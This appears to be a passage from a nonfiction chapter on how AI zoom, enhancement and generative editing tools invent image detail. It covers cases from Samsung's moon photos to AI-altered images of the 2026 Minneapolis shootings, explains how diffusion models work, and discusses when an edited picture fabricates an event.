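The errors also tend to make scenes look more ordinary than they were. If squares with a bright left half were nine times as common as squares with a bright right half, a model that always drew the more common kind would be right nine times out of ten, but wrong every time the scene was unusual. That works well for holiday pictures but poorly for anyone enlarging a photograph because something unusual may have happened.

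### The moon test

In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested one of Samsung's Galaxy phones, which had been producing surprisingly good pictures of the moon. According to PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI*, the user blurred a photograph of the moon to remove its detail, displayed it on a computer screen and photographed the screen with the phone. The resulting picture had surface features that the blurred image lacked. The phone could not have recovered these features by merging frames, because every frame showed the same blurred disc.

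Samsung told PetaPixel that the phone "does not apply any image overlaying". In a longer explanation, Samsung said its Scene Optimiser function has recognised the moon as an object since the Galaxy S21 series. The camera then combines more than ten frames, and a deep-learning "detail enhancement engine" removes the remaining noise and adds to the detail. Users can turn the function off, and it doesn't recognise a moon behind clouds.

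The denial and the experiment are compatible, because a neural network can add detail from other pictures without pasting in a stored photograph. Training leaves the pictures' common patterns in the numbers that make up the network. The best defence of the feature is that the added craters may well be correct. The same side of the moon always faces the Earth, so patterns learned from old pictures are unusually reliable. But the surface in the phone's picture, like Magnus's generated portrait of Lincoln, depends on how the subject generally looks. If a meteorite had made a new crater that evening, the phone could have left it out.

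Samsung also said it was improving Scene Optimiser to reduce confusion between the real moon and an image of it. This change would stop the Reddit experiment from working but would not affect what the phone adds to photographs of the sky.

The moon is an easy subject for this kind of software, but PetaPixel also reported a zoomed photograph from another Reddit user in which the windows of a distant building seemed to have turned into Korean or Chinese characters. Someone tried to translate the characters and got gibberish.

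### Google's Pro Zoom

Google went further in August 2025 with Pro Res Zoom (now called Pro Zoom) on the Pixel 10 Pro, which it applies to distant subjects in general. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* calls it the first diffusion model to run in the Pixel's camera. Diffusion models make pictures by removing noise, usually over many steps, but this one works in a single step and starts from the blurry crop. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* says the phone uses the shapes and colours in the crop and fills in the rest, adding details "that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture on its own".

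Early results varied with the subject. Android Authority's *The first Pixel 10 Pro Res Zoom samples show up online* (2025) found a city skyline at 30x convincing at first glance. At 100x, the lettering on Mario Kart artwork in a shop no longer resembled the English alphabet, and a passenger jet had an engine that wasn't attached to its wing. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* compared the phone's photo of the moon with one from a digital telescope, and judged many craters convincing but not entirely accurate.

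Human faces were the obvious danger. Android Authority demonstrated this by running one low-resolution, AI-generated face through a diffusion upscaler eight times with identical settings. The results looked like slightly different people, with different eyes, eyebrows and hairlines. If the face had belonged to a real person, at most one of the eight could have been accurate. Google told journalists before the launch that the camera behaves differently when it detects a person, to prevent "inaccurate representation", and said that the diffusion model does not process people at all.

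Boone and Rathi (2026) announced the extension to 120x on 12 August in *The Pixel 11 series*. They warn in a footnote that results may vary, but the footnote does not mention people. According to PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026), however, the exclusion of people still holds, and Pro Zoom sharpens animals and objects but won't modify people. The exclusion protects someone only if the phone detects them, and a person in the far distance may cover very few pixels. It does not protect writing, and the review found that the phone replaces text too small to read with nonsense shapes.

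About two weeks after the launch, there was a partial lunar eclipse. Droid Life reported that many people posted crisp pictures of it from their new phones as proof of a superb camera, apparently unaware that generative AI had helped make them, and that other Reddit users mocked them for days. Based on Google's figures for the lens, the moon is about 220 recorded pixels across at 120x, so each pixel covers roughly 16 kilometres of lunar surface. That is enough detail to record where the Earth's shadow fell, but not the small craters around it.

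Pixel 10 Pro owners can check an enhanced photograph against the original. Android Authority notes that the phone keeps the unprocessed version beside the enhanced one and writes a record of the AI processing into the file. A person who receives only the enhanced picture, perhaps as a screenshot, has neither the original nor the record.

### Recovering the earlier picture

Masud and colleagues, who worked at Samsung's AI centre in Toronto and the University of Toronto, provide some of the clearest examples of misleading reconstruction. On one blurred licence plate, the letters R and M became A and N, and an 8 came to look like a B. On another, "GQB" became "608". The word "mall" appeared on a distant sign that had read "mail". In an enlarged face, the gaze and the shape of the mouth and teeth changed. The team chose some examples by hand and tested publicly available research models, so the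 results do not measure how often Galaxy phones make the same mistakes.

Brightening dark pictures can cause similar errors, because a dark recording contains little signal and a lot of noise. In one case, the AI made a dim photograph of a QR code look better but made the code unreadable, although a phone could scan the original and open the web address.

Masud and colleagues consider most invented detail, such as a sharper edge or a bit of texture, harmless. They worry about the exceptions, such as a car owner facing evidence from a photo in which the camera altered the license plate. They propose letting the user recover the picture as it was before the AI module changed it.

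At the moment of capture, the camera has both the earlier picture and the finished one. Saving both would require a second file, which takes up space, so Masud and colleagues instead train a small neural network to predict the difference between them and save the 180 KB network inside the photograph's file. To recover the earlier picture, a program runs the finished photograph through the network and subtracts the predicted difference. They train the network only to match pixels, to keep it from inventing detail.

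They scored the recovered pictures by peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in which higher is better:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

An increase of about 3 decibels halves the squared error. The method scored 32.96 decibels on enlarged natural images, 31.26 on enlarged text and 36.34 on brightened low-light pictures, which correspond to typical errors of about 5.7, 7.0 and 3.9 levels on the scale from 0 to 255. The low-light score slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the pictures to be recovered are dark and an error of four levels is a larger share of a dark pixel's value.

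The saved information matters most where the finished picture gives few clues to the earlier one. A much larger network (64 MB) without this information scored 32.25 on natural images but only 27.22 on text and 23.04 on low light. It could not infer from a brightened picture how dark the original had been. Masud and colleagues also tried storing the difference between the two pictures as an ordinary JPEG. With 12-megapixel images and about 180 KB of storage, the JPEG reached 27.44 decibels, while their network reached 35.12.

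The method is not ready for phones. Tuning the network to each photograph took about three seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, and Masud and colleagues did not test it on a phone. Even a perfect recovery would return the blurred plate, not the true number, but an unreadable plate is much safer for a court or an insurer than a clear one with the wrong letters.

### "Enhanced" images from Minneapolis

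Anyone can now ask a chatbot to sharpen someone else's footage, and many people did in January 2026, after federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis. On 7 January a masked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer shot Renee Good. Within hours, X users were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "unmask" him (NPR, *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026). The fact-checking organisation Lead Stories (2026) found that Grok had generated unmasked faces from screenshots of a video in which the officer kept his mask on.

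In the equation, A had removed the lower half of the man's face, so his mouth could have had almost any shape without changing the recording. Giancarlo Fiorella, research director at the investigative group Bellingcat, explained in CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* that the software fills such a gap with a face based on other people in its training images.

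The agent was Jonathan Ross, and his face did not match the generated one, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026). By then, people had attached the name Steve Grove to the face Grok had invented. In *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, Tuquero (2026) found a gun-shop owner of that name in Springfield, Missouri. He told PolitiFact that Meta had removed his personal Facebook account and quickly denied his appeal. Another Steve Grove is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, and CP24 reports that people online began searching for him and targeting him too.

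On 24 January federal agents shot Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. A bystander had filmed the struggle, and a sharp still from the video soon spread online. Thompson, in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, traced the still to a blurred frame 1 minute and 3 seconds into a copy of the video posted by Drop Site News. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, identified the tool used to alter it as Google's Gemini, based on SynthID, an invisible watermark Google puts in images its AI creates or edits.

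The bodies in the still are roughly where they were in the video, but much of the detail is false. A kneeling agent has no head or hands. Another agent's hand, clear enough to show a wedding ring, appears where his head should be. A boot has turned into something like a block of ice. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) also points out a leg that blends into a gun on the ground.

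A more plausible error did more harm. The software filled in a small, indistinct patch of the frame so that the object in Pretti's right hand looked like a handgun, and users shared the enhanced picture as proof that he was armed. Raymond Thomas, a retired US general, posted it in response to statements that a White House official and the attorney general had made about the shooting. Other videos show that Pretti was holding a phone. He owned a gun and had carried it in a holster, but Thompson reviewed the footage frame by frame and found that an agent in a grey coat had already taken it by the moment in the picture. The error concerned the main question in dispute, because the Department of Homeland Security maintained that agents had fired in self-defence after he approached them with a handgun.

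People who condemned the shooting used the same picture. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, displayed it on the Senate floor in a speech that, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, also opposed a funding bill for the Department of Homeland Security. On 30 January his office admitted the mistake. Channels TV's *'Misrepresent Reality': AI-Altered Shooting Image Surfaces In US Senate* quotes a spokesperson as saying that staff had not realised the image "had been slightly edited". The phrase understates the change, since the editing had removed a man's head, but it suggests that the staff had thought of the picture as a real photograph that had been retouched.

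Television viewers saw a different enhanced image, a portrait of Pretti in his nurse's scrubs. The cable channel MS NOW aired it on a programme that Fox News identifies as *Deadline: White House*. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) explains that the original was a poor-quality photograph of his official portrait. The enhanced version gave him broader shoulders, more tanned skin and a less pronounced nose, and garbled the embroidery on his shirt. Critics accused the channel of making him more handsome. MS NOW said it had taken the picture from the internet without knowing it had been altered. The *Daily Mail* also ran the portrait. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported on 29 January that no credible news outlet had published the enhanced still of the shooting.

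Hany Farid, the forensics researcher, told AFP that AI enhancement "tends to hallucinate details". Fiorella says that after the government released a photograph of Pretti's confiscated gun, people used AI tools to look for it in the blurry footage and got sharp pictures of a weapon that did not match.

Four days after the shooting, a Facebook page posted an "enhanced" video that seemed to show the gun going off in an agent's hand as he ran away with it. The caption described the misfire as alleged, suggested that it had startled the other agents into shooting, and said AI had made the bullet easier to see. Lead Stories' *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* (2026) argued that the video should be called "AI-generated" rather than "enhanced", because the original footage contains no muzzle flash, smoke or sparks for the software to sharpen.

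## How generative tools add, remove and invent content

Many AI image tools use a diffusion model to generate details that are missing from the original footage, such as a muzzle flash. Google runs this kind of program on the Pixel's blurry zoom crops. A diffusion model can also fill in a missing area of a photograph, or generate an image from a written description alone.

### From random noise to a picture

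Developers train a diffusion model by spoiling good pictures and making the model undo the damage. They take a captioned photograph, rescale its pixel values so that black is −1 and white is 1, and mix in random noise:

noisy value = a × original value + b × noise

The two weights satisfy a² + b² = 1, so the picture fades into static as b approaches 1. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise in every pixel. The training program then measures how far off the estimate was:

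loss = average of (true noise − estimated noise)²

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, and the noise is −0.5. The noisy value is 0.18. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the program can recover the original, because (0.18 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.6. If the network estimates −0.2, the recovered value is 0.375, and the loss for that pixel is 0.09. The program adjusts the network to reduce such errors and repeats this with millions of pictures at every level of noise. When the noise is heavy, the pixels show very little of the original picture, so the network can only do well by learning what pictures with that caption usually look like.

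To make a new picture, a program fills the frame with pure noise and has the network estimate the noise in it. The program removes some of the estimated noise and runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result, often for a few dozen rounds. The initial noise comes from a random number generator, whose starting number is called the seed. Changing the seed changes the picture, but the same seed, prompt and settings will normally reproduce it.

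It may seem odd that this works, since a network that minimises squared error should output a blur. The square from the discussion of zoom, whose halves are 160 and 40 in one order or the other, shows why the result comes out sharp. One number can stand for the choice: +1 for a bright left half, −1 for a bright right half and 0 for even grey. When both are equally likely, the best estimate of the clean value is

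tanh(a × current value / b²)

where tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose that partway through the process, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, noise has left the current value at 0.3. The estimate is 0.27, which is nearly grey but leans slightly towards a bright left half. The program moves a little towards that estimate, lowers the noise and estimates again.

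| Weight of picture | Weight of noise | Estimate of left and right halves, starting from 0.3 | The same, starting from −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 116 and 84 | 84 and 116 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 137 and 63 | 63 and 137 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 160 and 40 | 40 and 160 |

Each round strengthens the slight random lean until the square has a sharp edge. The two runs end in opposite pictures, even though the scene is the same in both.

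The prompt steers this process through a technique called guidance. Developers leave out the captions of some training pictures, so the network learns to estimate noise with or without one. When making a picture, the program computes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = u + w × (c − u)

Here u is the estimate without the prompt, c is the estimate with it, and w is a weight above 1. If u is 0.10 and c is 0.30, a weight of 5 gives 1.10. Higher weights make the picture match the prompt more closely and make the results less varied. But the prompt still leaves most of the picture unspecified. "A woman in a green jacket at a restaurant table" specifies the colour of the jacket but not the woman's face, which depends on the seed and on the faces in the training pictures.

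### Filling a hole in a photograph

Inpainting confines the process to part of a photograph. The user marks an area, and the program turns the selection into a mask, *m*, with the value 1 inside the area and 0 outside. In one common method, the program restores everything outside the mask after each round, using the original photograph with a matching amount of noise:

picture = m × generated + (1 − m) × noised original

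This uses the same compositing formula, but the foreground is generated. Because the surroundings stay fixed, the network has to produce something that fits them. A table edge that enters the hole on one side will usually come out on the other, and the lighting will roughly match. The forger who added Jane Fonda to the photograph of John Kerry had to fit her into the scene by hand.

Removal and addition differ only in what the user marks and asks for. A user can remove a guest from the dinner photograph by marking the guest and letting the program fill in background, or add one by marking an empty chair and describing a person.

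With ten different seeds, the tool might fill the removed guest's place with ten different things, such as bare wallpaper, a coat over the chair or a half-open door. All of them could fit the surroundings, but at most one could match what was behind the guest. As with the sand that replaced the litter, the fill does not depend on what was really there, because the program never receives that part of the scene.

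A diffusion model also has more source material than Content-Aware Fill did, so it can put a vase on a sideboard when the photograph contains no other vase. Adobe's *Image editing just got smarter with AI in Photoshop and Firefly*, from March 2026, lists separate tools for filling, removing and expanding. It also describes a feature in Photoshop's web version that lets users draw on a photograph and type a request for flowers or mountains in that spot.

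Apple's removal tool, Clean Up, shows how quickly object removal has improved. Allison Johnson (2026) tested it in a developer beta of the iPhone software iOS 27 for *The Verge* article *Apple's new AI photo editing tools mostly work, for better and worse*. The previous version ran entirely on the phone and left odd smears where it had removed things. The new one can send the work to larger models in the cloud, and it removed strangers from her backgrounds without trouble. In a June 2026 interview, *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, Jon McCormack, who runs Apple's camera and photo software, said the company was taking a more measured approach than its competitors and wasn't "doing AI for the sake of AI".

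### Extending the frame

An extension tool fills an area outside the original frame. The recorded scene borders this area on only one side, so it constrains the filling less than it would constrain a hole in the middle. Apple (2026) announced its version, Extend, in June as a way to add space around subjects or straighten a horizon without cropping anything important. The user pinches the photograph to make room around it and taps a button, according to iPhone Life's *How to Extend a Photo on Your iPhone with iOS 27* (2026). Those steps include no written prompt, so the user controls the size of the added area but not its content.

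Apple limits how far a picture can be extended to 25%, though accounts differ on what the figure measures. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains the goal of iOS 27's new AI features in Photos* gives the limit as 25% on each side, but in the interview it quotes, McCormack describes making the frame 25% bigger. MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App* does not mention a limit. If the limit is 25% on each side, the camera recorded much less of a fully extended picture than if the whole frame grows by 25%.

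| Meaning of the limit | Size of the new frame, with the old one as 1 | Share of it that the camera recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 25% added on each side | 2.25 | 44% |
| 25% wider and 25% taller | 1.56 | 64% |
| 25% more area | 1.25 | 80% |

On the most generous interpretation, more than half of the finished picture could be invented. Most uses need far less. For example, straightening a photograph that tilts by two degrees, without cropping it, means inventing about 7% of the new frame, in thin wedges along the edges.

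Apple also lets people extend a photograph only once, which McCormack explained is meant to stop them from enlarging it repeatedly. After three extensions of 25% per side, about 9% of the picture would be what the camera recorded.

These limits restrict how much a tool invents but don't make its inventions accurate. Johnson found that Extend added only a little padding, seemed to leave people unchanged, and sometimes would not extend a photograph in certain directions. It also tended toward symmetry. When she extended a picture of a rally car that ran out of the frame, the tool added a side mirror to match the visible one. That was a sensible guess, although a rally car is more likely than most cars to have lost a mirror. In another picture, Extend added a potted plant to a side table. Johnson thought it looked reasonably convincing, but the plant did not exist, and she said she would feel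 weird about posting the picture on Instagram.

Adding a plant to a picture of a living room rarely matters, but the same kind of edit can cause more trouble near a person's body, as in the 2024 dispute over an altered picture of the Australian politician Georgie Purcell.

### Moving the camera afterwards

Apple's Spatial Reframing, which the app calls Reframe, changes the viewpoint of a finished photograph. The user drags the picture and sees the perspective shift as if the camera had stood somewhere else. This takes geometry as well as generation, because near things move across the picture more than distant ones when a camera moves sideways:

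shift = f × B / Z

B is the distance the camera moves, Z is the distance to the object, and f is the focal length measured in pixels, roughly 3,000 for the main camera of a phone. Suppose the photographer at the dinner had stood 10 centimetres to one side. A guest two metres away would shift by 150 pixels, but the wall six metres away would shift by 50. A strip of wall 100 pixels wide would therefore appear from behind the guest. The camera did not record that strip, so a model has to generate it.

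The software also needs the distance to everything in the picture. MacRumors describes Reframe as using spatial information that the iPhone gathers when it takes a picture. The tool also works on older photographs and pictures from other companies' cameras, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Bring AI Reframing and Editing Tools to Photos App* (2026), and MacStories' *Three Features Coming to Photos This Fall via Apple Intelligence* adds that an iPhone with a single lens is enough. Where no depth measurements exist, the software presumably estimates the distances from the picture itself, and a wrong estimate would move an object to the wrong place.

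Before the user commits to a new view, the app blurs the areas it will generate. PetaPixel's *Apple's Photos App is Getting Three New AI-Powered Editing Tools* (2026) reports the same preview for Extend. AppleInsider's *Spatial Reframing will fix your bad iPhone photos with iOS 27* explains that the model then replaces the blur with content based on the original photograph. The blur is useful because it shows which areas will be invented, but it does not appear in the finished picture.

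Johnson could move the viewpoint only about as far as she could have moved her arm when taking the picture, but the results were stranger than those of Extend, especially at close range. By the formula, if a camera 40 centimetres from someone's nose moves 10 centimetres, the nose shifts by 750 pixels, while an ear 10 centimetres further back shifts by 600. The model then has to invent cheek to fill a gap of up to 150 pixels. Johnson's reframed selfies looked skewed and a little uncanny. On a stage ten metres away, with a backdrop two metres behind it, the same movement opens a gap of only 5 pixels. Johnson found that distant scenes looked more realistic but changed so little that she wondered what the point was.

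Her most awkward result came from a talk by Apple executives. She had sat off to the side and could see very little of one of the men on stage. When she moved the viewpoint to show more of him, the software "kind of made up a guy" next to Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software.

### Apple's claim that the moment survives

In its announcement, Apple promised edits that would respect "the original moment as it was captured". McCormack went further in the interview quoted by 9to5Mac, saying that in his own examples "the moment was preserved" and there was "nothing that became fake about it". His colleague Della Huff gave the main reason, which is that Spatial Reframing generates new content only where the perspective has shifted.

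For many pictures this is a fair defence. Someone who straightens a beach photograph and gets two thin wedges of extra sand still has a picture of the same afternoon. But Huff's rule only limits where the software may invent content, so that content can still be false. The man beside Federighi appeared in the kind of area where the rule allows new content.

The man is also a more complicated case than the potted plant, because an executive really was sitting there. The picture correctly shows that Federighi had company, but the software generated the man's appearance, so the picture is not evidence of who the executive was, what he was wearing or whether he looked bored.

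Johnson tested a June beta, and Apple could have changed the tools before releasing iOS 27 in mid-September. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for the released software includes Clean Up, Extend and Reframe, for the iPhone 15 Pro and newer models that support Apple's AI features. Joe Rosensteel, a visual effects artist with more than 20 years' experience, examined the tools in November 2026 in Six Colors' *Casting an expert eye on Apple's AI photo-retouching features* and described the changes since the summer as incremental. His description gives no reason to think that Apple has stopped the tools from inventing objects, though the same edits that produced the plant and the man might turn out differently now.

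Rosensteel found that the tools can also damage the parts of the photograph they are meant to keep. They can cap the resolution, filter the surviving pixels, blur the boundaries and shift colours, and Apple does not always tell the user. The new areas also don't match the original sensor noise. In his trade, the first lesson is to change only the pixels that the effect requires. A button in the app switches between the edited and unedited versions, but the damage may be too small to see when the picture is shrunk to fit the screen.

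He does not think this makes the tools illegitimate. He argues that people are editing pictures of their own lives, which nobody should treat like courtroom evidence. He objects that users can't weigh a loss they don't know about. The loss also weakens the idea that an edited picture divides cleanly into recorded and generated parts.

### Instructions without a mask

The boundary between recorded and generated areas can disappear when someone edits a photograph by describing the change. Developers typically train a model for this on before-and-after pairs of pictures, each with an instruction describing the change. The model takes a photograph and an instruction such as "remove the man on the left" and generates a complete new picture, using the old one as a guide. Unless the developer adds a mask or some other safeguard, the faces of the other people in the photograph may change.

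Compression can also alter parts of a picture that the user didn't ask to change. Many diffusion models save computing time by working on a condensed version of the picture. The original Stable Diffusion reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 colour values to 16,384 numbers, runs the diffusion process on those, and then expands the result with a separate network. That network has to supply the fine detail, so small print and distant faces can change. A program can paste the original pixels back outside the edited area, but only if the boundary of that area is defined.

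An average score can hide such changes. Suppose an instruction to brighten a candle leaves a 12-megapixel dinner photograph identical except for the candle and the lettering on one name card. The lettering covers 60 by 40 pixels, or 0.02% of the frame, and each of its pixels is off by 100 levels. Outside the candle, the mean squared error is only about 2, which gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 45 decibels. That is far better than the 36 decibels of the best recovery in the tests by Masud and colleagues, even though the card now has someone else's name on it. A useful test of an editing model therefore has to compare the faces and words in the two images, as well as measuring pixel error.

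Developers can avoid much of the risk by having the AI operate ordinary editing tools. Adobe Research describes a project in which a language model retouches photographs this way. The standard generative approach can alter everything in an image, which Niloy Mitra, one of the researchers, calls "too much freedom". His team limited the model to a fixed set of Photoshop-like tools, partly to preserve the identity of what the picture shows.

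RetouchIQ, a related experiment rather than an Adobe product, turns a description of how a photograph should look into specific adjustments in professional software. Adobe Research's *Teaching an AI Agent to Retouch Photos* (2026) reports that RetouchIQ got the highest scores for semantic consistency and perceptual quality on a new benchmark of 300 images.

Two programs can handle the same request, to make a dinner photo look warmer, in quite different ways. One raises the red values and lowers the blue ones, so everybody's face still comes from what the sensor recorded. The other may generate the whole scene again in warmer light. A viewer cannot tell which has happened from the wording of the request or a quick look at the result. Adobe's AI Assistant for Photoshop, which entered public beta on the web and on phones in March 2026, accepts requests to refine lighting and to change the background.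 A user can therefore ask for an adjustment and for invented scenery in a single sentence.

### How much of the recording is left

The operations leave very different amounts of the original photograph.

| Operation | What survives of the recording | What the new content depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Removal with a mask | Everything outside the mask, if the program leaves those pixels alone | The surroundings, the training pictures and the seed |
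| Extension | The old frame, as a smaller share of the new one | The edges of the old frame, the training pictures and the seed |
| Change of viewpoint | Most visible surfaces, in new positions | Measured or estimated depth, nearby surfaces and the training pictures |
| Instruction without a mask | The general likeness, but perhaps no exact pixel values | The whole photograph, the instruction, the training pictures and the seed |
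| Text-to-image generation | Nothing, because there was no recording | The prompt, the training pictures and the seed |

The proportion of a photograph left unaltered is a poor guide to how misleading the picture is. Removing the only person who could contradict an alibi might change 2% of the image, while a beach photograph extended with generated scenery could be more than half invented and mislead nobody. The proportion does indicate how much a sceptical viewer can still check. A photograph with one inpainted chair still shows the real room, the real guests and perhaps a clock on the wall. A picture generated from text contains no such record of a real event, even if every face in it looks familiar.

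Apple's Image Playground app now offers that kind of generation as well. It used to make cartoonish pictures, but Engadget's *iOS 27 gets new AI photo editing tools* (2026) reports that the new version produces photorealistic ones and can include several people from the user's photo library. The limits that McCormack and Huff described apply to Extend and Reframe in the Photos app. In Image Playground, according to MacRumors, a user can select part of a photograph of a friend and add a realistic hat. That hat need not match any real one, whereas the hat Magnus imagined pasting onto Lincoln came from a photograph.

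## What counts as depicting an event that never happened

Adding a realistic hat to a picture of a friend misrepresents how he looked. Putting a glass of whisky in his hand in a picture of him behind a steering wheel shows him drinking at the wheel, which he never did.

A picture fabricates an event when it shows something that did not happen and someone presents it as a photograph of that event. To check the first condition, a viewer can describe in a plain sentence what the picture shows and ask whether a witness would deny it. If a picture shows thirteen colleagues at a dinner that only twelve attended, those twelve would deny that "thirteen colleagues ate together." The line between a detail and an event is vague and depends on what people want to know. For example, a hat hardly matters in a holiday picture, but it matters a great deal if the police are looking for a man in a hat.

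### Why it takes both conditions

If the restaurant prints the picture of thirteen guests in a brochure, captioned "illustration", the picture shows a dinner that never took place, but nobody has said that it did. The same file can meet the second condition later, when someone else uses it. After Donald Trump visited an airport in Tampa, Florida, on 31 July 2020, a Twitter user posted a crudely doctored picture that exaggerated the size of the crowd. He said he had thought it was an obvious joke. Kertscher (2020), in *No, White House didn't release a doctored image of Trump's airport crowd*, recounts that a Facebook user then claimed the White House had released the picture. That claim turned the joke into a forgery, although the picture itself had not changed.

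A label also has to reach the people who see the picture, and *Time*'s small print about its O.J. Simpson cover probably didn't.

A real photograph with a false caption shows why the first condition matters. In October 2021, nine months after Trump left office, a Twitter account called White House Photos posted a picture of him at what looked like the South Lawn entrance, with the caption "Yesterday!" PolitiFact found that the account was not official and the photograph was not recent. Trump really had stood there, so correcting the date would make the post honest. Hippolyte Bayard's picture of himself as a drowned man also needs only an accurate caption to be honest. The picture of thirteen guests would still show an event that never happened, whatever date or place the caption gave.

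Neither condition requires anyone to lie. The Senate staff who displayed the enhanced picture of Alex Pretti's shooting believed it was real. A program can produce a picture that meets the first condition, but a person usually has to meet the second, often by posting the picture without comment. But camera apps save their output among the user's photographs, where anyone scrolling through will take it for a photograph.

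There are four ways a picture can show something that did not happen. A detail of a real event may be false, or real parts from different moments may appear as one moment. An editor may have added, removed or replaced a participant, or the whole scene may be invented. One false detail can do more damage than a wholly invented scene, so these categories do not rank pictures by seriousness.

### False details in real events

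In January 2026, officers in Minnesota arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, and two other people for allegedly disturbing a church service during a protest against the government's immigration crackdown. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of the arrest. The White House then posted an altered version that showed Levy Armstrong crying. Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the change and acknowledged it only indirectly, in a later post by its deputy communications director.

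The picture shows a woman weeping during a real arrest, but she did not weep. Although the tears cover only a tiny part of the frame, they make the picture a false statement about what she did. The administration had posted plenty of AI imagery before, much of it cartoonlike, but Fortune (2026) reported that this picture raised new alarm because it was realistic. A cartoon style serves as a rough label, which this picture lacked.

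Another false detail spread in May 2026, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing. A picture posted in a Thai Facebook group showed Trump bowing to Xi. Thai PBS's *Manipulated image of Donald Trump bowing to Xi Jinping* compared it with footage from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which the two men shake hands. According to Fact Crescendo's *Viral Image of Trump "Bowing" to Xi in Beijing Is Digitally Altered*, someone seems to have altered a genuine photograph of the handshake by bending Trump's upper body downwards.

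Thai PBS also ran the picture through Hive Moderation, a commercial detector, which found no evidence that AI had generated it. The forger may have used conventional tools, or the detector may have missed something. Either way, the picture shows a fabricated event, because Trump did not bow.

### Real parts joined into one moment

Google's Best Take, which arrived with the Pixel 8 in October 2023, swaps faces between group photographs taken within seconds of each other. Onyeukwu (2024) explains in *How Best Take makes your group photos better* that the software uses timestamps to find pictures from the same sequence, compares head positions and expressions, and suggests faces that are smiling at the lens. In this manual version, the user can accept the suggestion or choose each person's expression separately. Other AI models then blend in the chosen faces and repair the background.

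People want this because a group rarely looks good all at once. Suppose five people pose for four frames, and each has a good expression in 60% of frames, independently of the others. All five look good together in only about 8% of frames, so the chance that at least one of the four frames works is 28%. Best Take needs only one good face per person from anywhere in the sequence, which raises the chance to 88%. But choosing one of four faces for each of five people allows 1,024 combinations, and the camera recorded only four of them.

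Lillian Chen, a product manager for Google Photos, argues that a composite of pictures taken in quick succession shows "essentially the same moment" and feels true to people's memory. For Philip Berne, writing in TechRadar's *I'll keep my terrible family photos, Google*, a photograph captures a specific moment that happens only once. He asks what he would be cherishing if he looked at a composite, and whether he would remember "that moment that never really happened".

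Berne's standard is too strict if it rules out every picture made from several frames, since phones merge frames routinely. Best Take, though, chooses a different instant for each person. Chen is right that the composite correctly shows who came, where they stood and what they wore. But they may never have all smiled at once, in which case a family that displays the picture as a photograph has fabricated a very small event. The tool can also make a "worst take" that gives everyone a ridiculous expression, which nobody would defend as the way the moment really was. Onyeukwu quotes Isaac Reynolds, the Pixel camera manager, describing this as his favourite use of the tool.

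Add Me, which followed on the Pixel 9 in August 2024, joins people photographed separately. One person photographs the group, then swaps places with one of its members. The phone shows the second photographer an overlay of the first picture so that the two shots line up, then merges them. According to PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 9's 'Add Me' Tool* (2024), the result looks "as if everyone was captured in the same frame at the same time".

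Michael Specht, a product manager for the Pixel camera, used the feature on a glacier in Iceland, where his family had nobody to ask for help. He told Domus, in *What is a photograph in the age of AI, according to Google*, that the composite let them "combine these two moments in time". He said he could have used a tripod and a timer, but that would have been more complicated. The best defence of the feature is probably that the family was on the glacier together. Viewers who conclude from the composite that Specht went to Iceland with his family are right, and a tripod and timer would have produced nearly the same picture.

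Google's descriptions of who can appear are less consistent. *How we built Pixel's Add Me feature for easier group photos* (McHugh-Johnson, 2025) promises a picture with "everyone who was there", and Google's *Add Me on Pixel 10* describes "true-to-the-moment photography" that includes everyone present. But Google also suggests the tool for someone who was "late for the first shot". If the director had left the dinner after the first shot and a late colleague had then arrived for the second, Add Me could show the two of them together. Even if they had missed each other by only five minutes, the picture would show a meeting that never happened, as did the forged photo of John Kerry and Jane Fonda sharing a platform.

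The tool can even show the same person twice. McHugh-Johnson reports that the developers duplicated themselves because it was an easy way to test the software, and that visitors to the launch event enjoyed doing it too. Android Authority also mentions cloning people. Friends will understand that the image is a joke, but a stranger may conclude that the person has a twin.

Older composites of this kind often had a political purpose. Full Fact's *Doctored Hitler photo shared in wake of Trump assassination attempt* examined a picture of Hitler with a raised fist and people around him. The editor flipped most of Hitler's body but not the fist, and took one of the other figures from a 1933 photograph of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. Full Fact could not find the source of the woman beside him. The parts it traced came from real photographs of different scenes.

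### Participants added, removed or replaced

On 1 July 2026 the Facebook page Occupy Democrats posted a picture of an army officer carrying the "nuclear football", the briefcase that gives the president access to the nuclear arsenal. The briefcase appeared to be chained to a "diaper bag" held by Natalie Harp, one of Trump's aides. Malashenko (2026), in *ALTERED Photo Shows Army Officer With 'Nuclear Football' Chained To 'Diaper Bag'*, found that AI had added both the officer and the briefcase to the original photograph. Harp and her bag were really there, but the additions made the picture about the security of nuclear weapons.

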